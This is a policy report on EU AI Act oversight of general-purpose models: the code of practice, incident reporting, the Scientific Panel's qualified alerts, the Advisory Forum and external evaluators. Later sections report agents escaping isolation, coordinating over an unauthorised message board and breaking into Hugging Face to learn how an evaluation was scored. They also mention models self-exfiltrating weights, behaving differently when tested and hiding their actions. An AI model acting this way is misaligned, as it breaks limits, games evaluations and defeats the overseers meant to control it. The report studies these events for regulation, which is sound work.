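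Companies can reduce the harm a model can do by removing dangerous material from its training data, filtering requests and answers, training it to refuse dangerous requests, or opening access gradually, starting with customers they have checked. These safety measures must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

Security measures protect the model against theft and tampering. The company decides which attackers it needs to stop, including any among its own staff, and chooses protections accordingly. It may skip this step for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

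#### The model report

Before releasing a model, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each. Random selection prevents the company from picking only examples in which its model behaved well. The company also describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and attaches any available reports from outside evaluators.

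The AI Office receives the report but does not approve the model, so officials who find the reasoning weak have to use their formal powers. The public sees less than the Office does, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

#### Responsibility inside the company

Signatories also commit to deciding who is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's report on this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), distinguishes four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also provides a checklist for allocating them. In a laboratory, for example, the manager who launches a product might own its risks, while an internal auditor with no stake in the launch provides assurance. The report adds detail to the code and is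 no more binding than the code.

#### Incident reporting

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, which run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
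| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems as a serious breach. An agent's attack on another company's servers is less clearly covered, although the company would still have to report serious harm to property within 15 days. If an agent escapes and does no damage, the company must consider this near miss when it reviews its framework but may not have to report it. This is a weakness, because a harmless escape can reveal the same fault as a harmful one.

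### Who signed, who refused and what signing changes

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and called the copyright part over-reach. Meta is the most prominent company to refuse. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went far beyond the act. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also missing from the list.

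Meta, which did not sign the code, has the same duties under the act as Google, which did. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies, and the AI Office then focuses on whether it keeps its commitments. A company that has not signed faces more questions and must prove compliance in another way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission suggests that these companies compare their own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps.

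Signatories to the code can still face enforcement. Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and the first requests for information went to signatories as well.

The AI Omnibus left a drafting error in Articles 53 and 55, which still refer to providers that do not follow an "approved" code, although the Commission can no longer approve one. Read literally, the articles would now require even Google to show other means of compliance. The legislators plainly meant a code that the Commission has found adequate.

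### Whether the code is too soft or goes too far

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued in April 2025 that large technology companies had weakened the code through privileged access. Providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants relied on written comments and large online meetings. The chairs openly mentioned the workshops in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

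Providers' access does not prove that they influenced the code, and the chairs had a good reason to ask them which tests were technically possible. But several features of the final text suit the companies. It drops the performance indicators, lets each company choose its own limit for acceptable risk, and does not require every signatory to examine large-scale discrimination in full. It also includes two requirements that companies are unlikely to have asked for. Signatories must give outside evaluators access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

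The wording of the act gives Kaplan's complaint some support, since Article 55 does not mention forecasts, risk culture or free access for outsiders. But its duty to "assess and mitigate" risks is broad enough to require more than laboratory tests. The code is only one way to fulfil that duty, so Meta can propose different measures if they work as well.

In practice Meta has less freedom than this suggests, because regulators use the code as a benchmark even for companies that did not sign it. The Commission invites Meta to explain every gap between its measures and the code. In 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that might shape expectations worldwide.

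Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the safety measures in the code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. A passage in a policy document does not show that a company follows it, and the comparison predates the final text, but the findings are still evidence against the claim that the code imposes a mass of unfamiliar duties.

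The same finding also supports critics who call the code too soft, since a code that mostly records what leading companies already promise will not make them much safer. Its main effect is to turn promises that a company could drop at any time into commitments that the AI Office monitors. This is a gain, but its value depends on whether the Office is willing to reject a company's own definition of acceptable risk. The charge that the code is too soft is more serious here than the charge that it is excessive, because companies that object to the code can propose an alternative, while the public has no say in the level of risk a company accepts.

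### How the code can change or disappear

The AI Office can encourage a review of the code, and the Commission would then have to assess whether the new version was adequate. Because the code is voluntary, a signatory that disliked the changes could withdraw.

Signatories have also set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the code consistently. For example, members could compare how they interpret "near miss" before the Office has to take a position in a formal case. This is useful because the code leaves so much open to interpretation, but it also lets companies and their regulator settle what the code means in practice without the civil society groups that helped to draft it.

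Before the AI Omnibus, the Commission could have extended the code to companies that had not signed it, which would have bound Meta to a text it had rejected. Under Article 56(9), the Commission can still write binding common rules if it finds the code inadequate, but it would first have to reverse its 2025 assessment that the code was adequate. The July incidents might give it grounds to do so if they exposed a gap in the commitments themselves and not merely in how the companies carried them out.

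A harmonised standard would eventually replace the code as the main way to show compliance and, unlike the code, would create a presumption of conformity. The Commission would first have to request one. EN 18286 took more than three years from the first request to legal effect, so even a standard requested in early 2027 might not be ready before 2030. Models will have changed a great deal by then, and a code may suit them better because its drafters can revise it within months.

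## The Scientific Panel, the Advisory Forum and the qualified alert

The AI Office often needs scientific advice, for example on whether a company's tests show that a model is safe. Articles 67 to 69 of the AI Act give it two outside sources of advice. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, advises mainly on general-purpose models. The larger Advisory Forum includes companies, academics and civil society groups, and advises on the whole act. Neither can give companies orders, but the panel can send the Office a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert, and the Office must decide within two weeks whether to act on it.

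### Who sits on the panel

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The European Commission must select one to three nationals of each EU member state, and of each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries.

Of the 60 members on the European Commission's published list, 49 count towards the nationality quota, one more than the minimum. The other 11 are nationals of countries such as the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and China. Most members work at universities. The quota gives every member state a national on the panel, but it limits how many experts the Commission can recruit from the United States and Britain, where several leading laboratories are based.

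The Commission took a long time to set up the panel. It accepted applications from June to September 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). By then model providers had been under legal duties for ten months, and the Office would gain the power to enforce them two months later.

The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh works at the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Three other members, Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Céline Castets-Renard, led groups that drafted the code of practice. They know well what the code was meant to achieve, but they may be slower than an outsider to notice its flaws.

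### Independence from companies and from the Commission

During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, so a provider's former employees can serve. Members must also declare any interests, including those of close relatives, that people could reasonably see as compromising, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. If an academic's department receives money from Google but she has no contract with the company herself, the secretariat would have to judge from her declaration whether she should work on a Google model.

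The rules give the panel less protection from the Commission, which selects the members, renews their terms, assigns their tasks and formally appoints the chair. The Commission's AI Office and Joint Research Centre run the secretariat. Members may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone", according to *Article 68* as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. That includes the Commission, but an expert who hopes for a second term may still hesitate to embarrass it.

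### What the panel does

The act gives the panel five main kinds of work:

- It helps to develop methods for evaluating models, including benchmarks. Members could, for instance, design a test of whether an AI agent tries to leave its test environment.
- It advises on which models have systemic risk and on how to classify other models and systems.
- It helps national authorities that ask for support, including in cross-border investigations.
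- It supports the AI Office when the Commission has to rule on a contested national ban, such as a German ban on a Spanish hiring tool.
- It warns the Office of systemic risks.

For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It pays them a fee only if the AI Office requested the task. Members may also start work on their own initiative, including on an alert, but can then claim only expenses.

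Under Article 69, member states can call on the panel's experts to help enforce the act. If the Bundesnetzagentur did not know how to test the GPT model inside the hiring tool, it could ask for these experts. It would have to explain to the AI Office why it needed them, and the Office would weigh the request against the panel's capacity and the needs of other countries. Germany might have to pay for the advice at the same rate as the Commission, under a provision the European Parliament and Council rewrote in the AI Omnibus. Even so, getting a specialist for one case would cost a small country far less than hiring one permanently.

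### How the panel obtains information

The panel cannot demand documents from a company or access to its models. If a rapporteur needs information from OpenAI, at least 20 members, a third of the panel, must authorise a request to the AI Office. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary. If the Office agrees, the Commission can send OpenAI a formal request for information under Article 91.

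Only the rapporteur and contributors may then see the reply, for a limited time. The Office can withhold the reply if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

Read literally, the rules let members begin an alert on their own initiative, without the Commission's permission. But only a rapporteur can ask for information, and the Commission decides whether to appoint one, so members may have no way to get the company's documents.

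### The qualified alert, step by step

Article 90 and the implementing regulation together set out the procedure:

1. **Grounds.** The panel must have "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. It does not need proof.
2. **Preparation.** Members can decide to prepare an alert at any time, without a request from the Office.
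3. **Vote.** More than half of all members must approve it, which means 31 if the panel has its full 60.
4. **Contents.** The alert must give a contact point for the provider, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and any other information the panel considers relevant.
5. **Delivery.** The panel sends the alert and its evidence to the AI Office through a secure interface. It can later correct or withdraw the alert.
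6. **Decision.** Within two weeks of receiving a complete alert, the Office must decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or demand measures from the provider. If it decides to do none of these, it closes the alert.
7. **Follow-up.** Before acting, the Office informs the AI Board. The secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures.

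The Commission's draft of these rules required a qualified majority for an alert. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, argued in *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) that this was unnecessarily high for a warning that triggers no automatic action, and that a simple majority would be less likely to cause deadlock. The final text requires a simple majority.

An alert still needs a majority of the whole panel, so members who do not vote effectively count against it. Thirty votes in favour and none against would not be enough. The panel can reduce this problem through its rules of procedure, which may allow decisions by silence, where a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline.

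#### A hypothetical alert

Imagine that in early 2027 a company starts selling a model that took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, half the threshold for presumed systemic risk. The company has not notified the Commission. Several panel members try the model through its public interface and find that it breaks into simulated corporate networks as reliably as the most advanced models do.

They draft an alert on both grounds, because the network tests suggest a concrete risk and the model's abilities suggest that it belongs in the systemic-risk class despite its low training compute. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, from the act's preamble, describes alerts as a way to bring such models to the Office's attention.

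Thirty-one members vote for the alert, nine vote against and twenty do not reply, so it passes. The panel sends it on 1 March, and the Office would normally have to decide by 15 March. But on 10 March officials ask for the full test logs, which the panel supplies on 24 March. The alert counts as complete only from that day, so the new deadline is 7 April.

The Office might first ask the company for its own test results. The Commission might then designate the model as having systemic risk. Or officials might conclude that the simulated networks were unrealistically easy to break into, and close the alert.

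#### What the Office must answer

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may exercise the powers" in question after an alert. The preamble sounds more definite, since alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*. The article prevails over the recital, so the Office must consider an alert but may decline to investigate.

The Office has less to explain when it closes an alert than when it refuses either of the other requests involving the panel:

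| What the Office receives | Who must support it | Time to decide | Duty to give reasons for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | More than half of the panel | Two weeks | None stated |
| Panel's request for a provider's information | At least a third of the panel | Two weeks | Yes |
| National authority's request for the panel's help | The authority itself | Two weeks | Yes |

The panel is more certain to get an explanation when the Office refuses a request for documents than when it closes an alert, and the reverse should be true. After a refusal, the panel learns why and can try a narrower request. If the Office closes an alert that 31 experts supported, it does not expressly have to tell them which part of their evidence it found unpersuasive.

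The public may not learn of the alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but the rule does not mention alerts. The Future of Life Institute asked the Commission to publish alerts without naming the model or its provider, along with a summary of the Office's decision, but the Commission adopted neither proposal.

Publishing an alert about a model's hacking abilities immediately might attract criminals to the model, and even an anonymous alert could damage a company if journalists guessed its name. These risks are good reasons to wait until the Office has decided, and perhaps until the company has fixed the problem, but they don't justify keeping alerts secret permanently.

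### What the panel has done so far

No qualified alert was publicly known by early December 2026. The Commission's reports on the panel's meetings mention none, though the Office could have received one without announcing it.

The panel has had more visible influence through ordinary advice. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Virkkunen about AI models that had escaped their developers' control. Members also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and whether humans can still monitor how new models reason. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes.

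Those questions became legally binding because the Office put them in its own requests. The panel apparently did not have to use the formal procedure, which requires the support of 20 members. This informal route is quick and works well when the Office and the panel agree on what to ask. The formal procedure would matter more if the Office were reluctant to question a company.

On 23 November the panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person. The AI Office reported on its enforcement work and on where it needed scientific input, and members could propose topics of their own. The European Commission lists five areas in which they discussed the panel's initial work:

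- evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

The last four include the risks that signatories of the code of practice must always examine. Work on evaluations could help the Office judge companies' tests for all of these risks. However, almost six months after their appointment, the members were still defining the scope of this work.

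### The Advisory Forum

The Commission appointed the Advisory Forum on the same day as the panel, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It chose 174 members from more than 700 applications, for two-year terms that it can renew once. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do the standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

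The Forum must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and large and small companies within the commercial group. ECNL, a non-profit legal centre with a member on the Forum, counts only 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit, about a fifth of the total, in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). Rights groups will therefore need allies if the Forum votes on a disputed opinion, though the count does not prove that business has a majority, because academics may also represent non-commercial interests.

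ECNL also criticises the Commission for taking nine months to select the members after applications closed. As a result, the Forum had no say while the Commission prepared guidelines on high-risk systems in the first half of 2026 and the legislators negotiated the AI Omnibus.

At its second meeting, on 16 November, the Forum adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs for two years. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents non-commercial views. Catarina Santos Nunes, an executive at the Portuguese data analytics company Starkdata, represents commercial ones. Members also discussed AI companions (chatbots that people use as friends or partners) and AI agents, two subjects on which the AI Office may want advice, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

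These subjects suit the Forum's mixed membership. Whether a chatbot companion should discourage a lonely teenager from talking to it all night is partly a scientific question, but parents' groups, children's rights organisations and the companies know things that a panel of model evaluators might miss. The Forum could concentrate on how businesses use agents and leave the study of escapes to the panel.

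#### How its influence compares with the panel's

The Forum gives opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them. It cannot issue alerts or ask for a company's confidential documents, so the panel has much more influence over the supervision of individual models.

The Forum has more say in general rules because, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) describes, it has the right to be consulted on standardisation requests and common specifications. It could, for example, press for the next request to require publication of experts' affiliations. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would take part in that discussion as permanent members, even though the request would be addressed to one or more of them. They can warn the Forum if a deadline is unrealistic, but they also have an interest in conditions that are easy to meet.

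The Forum must publish an annual report on its activities. The report could show how often the Commission asked for the Forum's advice, which would help address ECNL's worry that consultation will be mere "box-ticking". To show whether the advice made any difference, the Forum would also have to record what the Commission did with it.

### The lead scientific adviser

The AI Office also has a post for its own lead scientific adviser. The post was vacant in June 2024, shortly after the Office opened, according to *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (Agence Europe, 2024). It was still vacant eighteen months later, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Office therefore had no lead scientific adviser while the code of practice was being written.

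Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, was appointed Lead Scientific Adviser at the AI Office as enforcement began (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*). He studies verification, which aims to establish rigorously how systems will behave, including those with an element of chance. According to the job advertisement quoted by Euronews (2025), the adviser leads the scientific approach to general-purpose AI across the Office and focuses on testing models, in close cooperation with the safety unit.

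The adviser works inside the Office and can help plan an evaluation from the start, including which access to demand and how to interpret the results. The panel usually gets involved when the Office asks for its opinion or when enough members agree on a warning. Abate can also answer more quickly, because he does not need anyone's vote. But because he works for the Office, he is less free than the panel to criticise it in public.

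The Commission's list of panel members still included Abate on 5 November, though it may have been out of date. If he held both positions, he could vote for an alert and then help the Office decide whether to act on it. The panel's conflict rules concern ties to AI companies and do not clearly forbid this, but in that case he should leave the panel or at least stay out of its votes on alerts.

### Whether part-time advisers can warn in time

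The panel's members have other jobs, and the Commission does not pay them for alerts they start themselves. They can test models that are already on sale and follow new research, so they may well spot a danger that develops over months. For example, they could notice from published papers that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to their behaviour.

A sudden danger inside a laboratory is much harder for them to detect. The implementing regulation does not give them automatic access to unreleased models, or to the safety reports that companies send the AI Office. They would have to learn of a model's escape from the company, an informant or the victim.

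The formal route to confidential information is also slow. Suppose the AI Office takes two weeks to approve the panel's request, the company has three weeks to reply, and the Office takes another two weeks to consider the resulting alert. That makes seven weeks, not counting the time members need to study the reply, write the alert and vote twice. A company could release a new model in that time.

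Only the rapporteur and two contributors may read the company's reply, but an alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 members would have to vote for it without having seen the confidential evidence. They might trust their colleagues' summary, but confidentiality rules could limit how much it reveals. The Commission could allow more members to read the documents in a secure room, though this would add some risk of leaks.

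The summer's events do not yet show whether the panel can warn in time. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, weeks after the panel was appointed. By the special meeting, about three months later, the panel was helping to investigate an incident the public already knew about.

Full-time staff are better suited to watching for sudden dangers. In August the AI Office advertised 40 posts for technical, legal and operational staff (De Biase, 2026, *L'AI Office si rafforza*). New employees could read companies' reports as they arrive and ask the panel about those that look wrong. The panel could then provide specialised knowledge and an independent opinion while working part-time.

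### Why the panel advises but does not decide

One argument for letting the experts decide is that if 31 of them believe a model is dangerous, officials with less technical knowledge have little basis for overruling them.

The Scientific Panel needs only a suspicion to issue an alert, and it does not have to hear from the company first. That is sensible for a warning, because the harm could occur while the panel waited for proof, but it would be unfair to take a product off the market on that basis. The Commission has to give a company the chance to respond before fining it, and has to defend its decisions in court.

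Officials must also consider matters on which the experts have no special authority. Restricting the model in the hypothetical alert might protect corporate networks but cut off hospitals that use it to read scans. Someone who answers to the European Parliament and the courts should make that choice. The panel can also be frank because it doesn't make the decision. Its members can say they are 30% confident that a model could help to design a weapon without having to decide whether to ban it.

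Officials might ignore a warning because acting on it would be expensive or start a trade dispute. The experts could then do little, since their duty of confidentiality limits what they may tell the public.

A duty to give reasons would reduce this danger without giving the panel the final say. The Office would have to tell the panel in writing why it was closing an alert, and publish a summary once it was safe to do so. The Commission could add this duty by amending its implementing regulation. That would require a vote by a committee of member states but no change to the AI Act.

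## Independent evaluators and researchers outside the regulator

Many people who test the most capable AI models for a living work for non-profits, universities and small firms, and are not on the Scientific Panel or any other body that the AI Act created. The Commission can appoint them to examine a model, AI companies hire them before a release, and some publish their own investigations.

### Experts the Commission appoints

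Under Article 92, the Commission may have outside experts evaluate a model on its behalf. They must meet the same criteria as members of the Scientific Panel: expertise in AI, independence from every AI provider, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. In its implementing regulation of July 2026, the European Commission gave itself three ways to find them:

- It can publish a call for expressions of interest. It may keep a standing list of suitable applicants and appoint people from it later without a new selection.
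- It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly.
- It can buy the work through public procurement.

A standing list would save time in an emergency only if the Commission had already drawn it up. Panel members are available sooner, but a member who had voted for a qualified alert could end up testing whether her own warning was right. The regulation does not forbid this, so the Commission should choose someone who did not vote for the alert.

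In July 2025 the AI Office invited bids for technical help, under contracts worth about EUR 9 million in total. They cover risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as software for testing AI agents. Such contracts can give the Office usable tests before a case begins. A contractor would still have to pass the independence check before the Commission could appoint it to run those tests on a provider's model under Article 92.

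#### Who counts as independent

The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

This could rule out some of the best candidates, leaving the regulator with fewer to choose from as laboratories hire more evaluators. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, announced a four-month project inside OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* on 16 November 2026. If the project ends in mid-March 2027, the Commission will have to take it into account when considering Apollo for any evaluation that starts before mid-March 2028, even of a Google model. The Commission could still appoint Apollo, because the regulation does not make a recent contract an automatic bar, but the provider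 would have obvious grounds to object.

Previous evaluation work for the Commission is also on the list of factors, but the regulation does not specify whether it counts for or against the expert. Such work could show that the Commission has already vetted the expert, or that the expert has come to rely on the Commission for income.

A provider can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. Without such a high standard, a company could object to one expert after another until the model was out of date.

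#### Secrecy during and after the work

Before appointing experts, the Commission must assess how they protect sensitive information. Once appointed, experts have the same duty of professional secrecy as EU officials, which continues after the work ends. These safeguards matter because an appointed expert may see a model's weights, which a provider would rarely give to an evaluator it hired itself.

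The regulation has no waiting period before an expert may take a job with the company whose model she examined. But outside lawyers and technical experts who read the Commission's unredacted file on behalf of an accused company must promptly inform the Commission if they go to work for that company or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation. The Commission should require at least as much of its own evaluators, whose findings could decide the case.

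The rules on evaluations also do not require publication of the results. The public may therefore learn less from an official evaluation than from one by a private evaluator who has negotiated the right to publish.

The Commission does not seem to have used these rules yet.

### Evaluators that companies hire

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice agree to have qualified, independent outsiders test their models as part of the risk assessment before release. A company can skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

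Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argued that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but cannot replace them, because a company's own teams know its systems best. Those teams do have the best technical knowledge, but they work for a company that wants to release the model, and an outsider can point out a problem that an employee would rather not raise.

#### The AI Office's proposed scores

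The code leaves much room for argument about who is qualified and independent. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’* that in early 2025 the Commission was building a network of evaluators and considering using it to draw up a shortlist for companies and itself. Members reviewed one another's evaluations at a workshop that spring, and the Commission planned to use the results in its implementing regulation, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*. Membership is a poor guide to quality because anyone who attended one of two workshops and agreed to join is a member.

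The AI Office has since proposed a scoring system, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It presented the proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. The Office had selected 20 organisations for their experience of evaluating models or their work on AI governance, and experts from 19 attended. Some of them would presumably be scored under the system, so they had an interest in the criteria, though it would have been hard to find people who understood the work and had no such interest.

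An evaluator's score would depend on two things:

- **Qualification** means knowledge of the subject and skill in evaluating models. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator needs people who understand biology as well as people who know how to get the most out of a model.
- **Independence** means freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. A laboratory's executive on the evaluator's board would be a managerial tie, a large contract a financial one, and control over which tests the evaluator runs an operational one.

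The participants mostly welcomed the proposal but raised concerns. They asked the Office to clarify how the scoring would work and made suggestions about the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The Office replied at the workshop and in a written report on 21 October. It described its answers as current views that may change as the field develops.

Financial and managerial ties are hard to score because they take many forms. An evaluator might take no money from a laboratory but depend on a donor who owns shares in it. Another might have a director who left the laboratory three years ago and still has friends there.

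#### An evaluator with one main client

Suppose a firm with 20 employees specialises in biological risks. It earns EUR 4 million a year: EUR 2.8 million (70%) from testing one laboratory's models and the rest from foundations.

The firm's employees include experienced biologists and have published respected evaluations, so it should score well on qualification. The founders own the firm and nobody from the laboratory sits on its board, which suggests managerial independence. Its operational independence is less clear because, although the firm designs its own tests, the laboratory supplies the computers and decides which version of the model the firm may examine.

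The firm's main weakness is its financial dependence on the laboratory. If the laboratory disliked a report and did not renew the contract, most of the firm's employees could lose their jobs. The managers could have this in mind while writing their conclusions, even if nobody at the laboratory mentioned it.

If the firm found a second laboratory that paid the same amount, its income would rise to EUR 6.8 million. The first laboratory's share would fall to 41%, but the share from AI companies as a whole would rise from 70% to 82%. This would be an improvement under a criterion based only on the largest client's share. The firm would be better placed to judge the first laboratory's models, but it would become more cautious about any finding that might alarm the whole industry.

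The result also depends on how the Office combines the marks. If it averaged marks out of ten, the firm might get nine for qualification and three for independence, and so score the same as an evaluator with six for each. A minimum mark for independence would prevent a firm's expertise from making up for its dependence on a client.

The same firm could earn 70% of its income from the laboratory and still meet the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 people have signed. The Forum, an association of research organisations, wants evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. It also says a laboratory should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it or make any payment depend on its findings. The firm could meet these conditions because it charges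 a fixed fee and does no other business with the laboratory.

#### What the scores would bind

The scores have no legal force of their own. The proposal is neither a delegated act nor an implementing act, and the AI Act does not give the Office power to license evaluators. A company would not break the law merely by hiring an evaluator with a poor score.

The scores could still influence enforcement. If a signatory of the code relied on our firm to show that its model was safe, the Office could doubt that the evaluation was independent and ask for more evidence or test the model itself. A company that has not signed the code must still evaluate its models under Article 55, and the Office would probably judge its evaluators the same way. Either company could argue that the Office's criteria were wrong, and a court would not be bound by them.

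The scores would not apply to the Scientific Panel or to experts the Commission appoints, as the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop makes clear. An evaluator could therefore be acceptable to the Office when a laboratory hires it but unacceptable for the Commission's own investigation.

Strict criteria could also make it easier for companies to claim that they searched and found no suitable evaluator, because few evaluators might reach a good score. The Office could limit this by publishing a list of evaluators it considers adequate, because a company would then have to explain why it had not hired one of them.

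### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Evaluators have often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. When a company uses an unreleased model internally, the danger also depends on the company's monitoring and security, which an outsider cannot judge by prompting the model. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

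Apollo's point about timing is sound, though Apollo has a stake in the argument because it does the kind of work it recommends. The AI Act's exemption for testing before release makes it unclear how far the Office can intervene at that stage, but an evaluator invited by the company can already be involved.

In an embedded evaluation, outsiders work inside a laboratory over a longer period, with access similar to an employee's. The leaders of several AI companies promised such access in September 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published later that month by the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers start with assessments of how their internal AI agents are monitored, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and whether the models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. It also recommends that the assessments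 be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Apollo's team of six will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

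The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but found that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September. Apollo describes its access as "scoped", meaning that it covers only agreed areas. Six people with limited access can still learn much more than they could from outside, but they may not know what their access leaves out.

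The AI Office is now considering what to expect of such arrangements. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November invites proposals for a workshop in January 2027. The Office wants advice on how to judge evaluators whose earlier work is confidential, what access they need, and when a company may redact or delay their reports. It is also considering public qualification tiers and waiting periods between jobs. It named the Forum's letter, GovAI's paper and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) as examples of existing proposals.

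Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). The teams would answer to a public authority and could not lose a contract over an unwelcome report. However, the EU would have to find the staff and would probably need new legislation to station them permanently in companies, since Article 92 allows evaluations only for specific purposes.

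### Investigations, briefs and open letters

#### METR on the Hugging Face break-in

In August 2026, METR published a brief investigation of the break-in. It found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

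METR could hardly have established this without OpenAI's records of what the agents did and wrote. Hugging Face's logs could show a break-in, but not how the agents reasoned or organised themselves. METR's analysis was independent, but it relied on OpenAI's records and might not have noticed if they were incomplete.

The findings are still useful to a regulator because they point to separate failures in isolating the agents and in monitoring them, and the AI Office can ask about each. It is not publicly known whether officials used METR's report to prepare their October questions to OpenAI.

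#### The UN panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appoints, devoted its first thematic brief, on 21 September, to the break-in. The panel has no power to inspect companies, so it combined what was known about the incident with wider research on AI agents. The release announcing the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), quotes the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio on three conditions for losing control: a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three were present that summer.

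The panel offers two possible explanations for the incident. OpenAI may have neglected basic cybersecurity, which it could correct with better isolation. The more serious possibility is that current training methods lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. In that case, better isolation would contain the problem without fixing it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it warns that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents.

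It also finds that the challenge for governments is shifting from models to agents. This is awkward for the AI Act, which has separate rules for models and for systems. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, tools and permissions, so an inquiry into one agent may involve both sets of rules.

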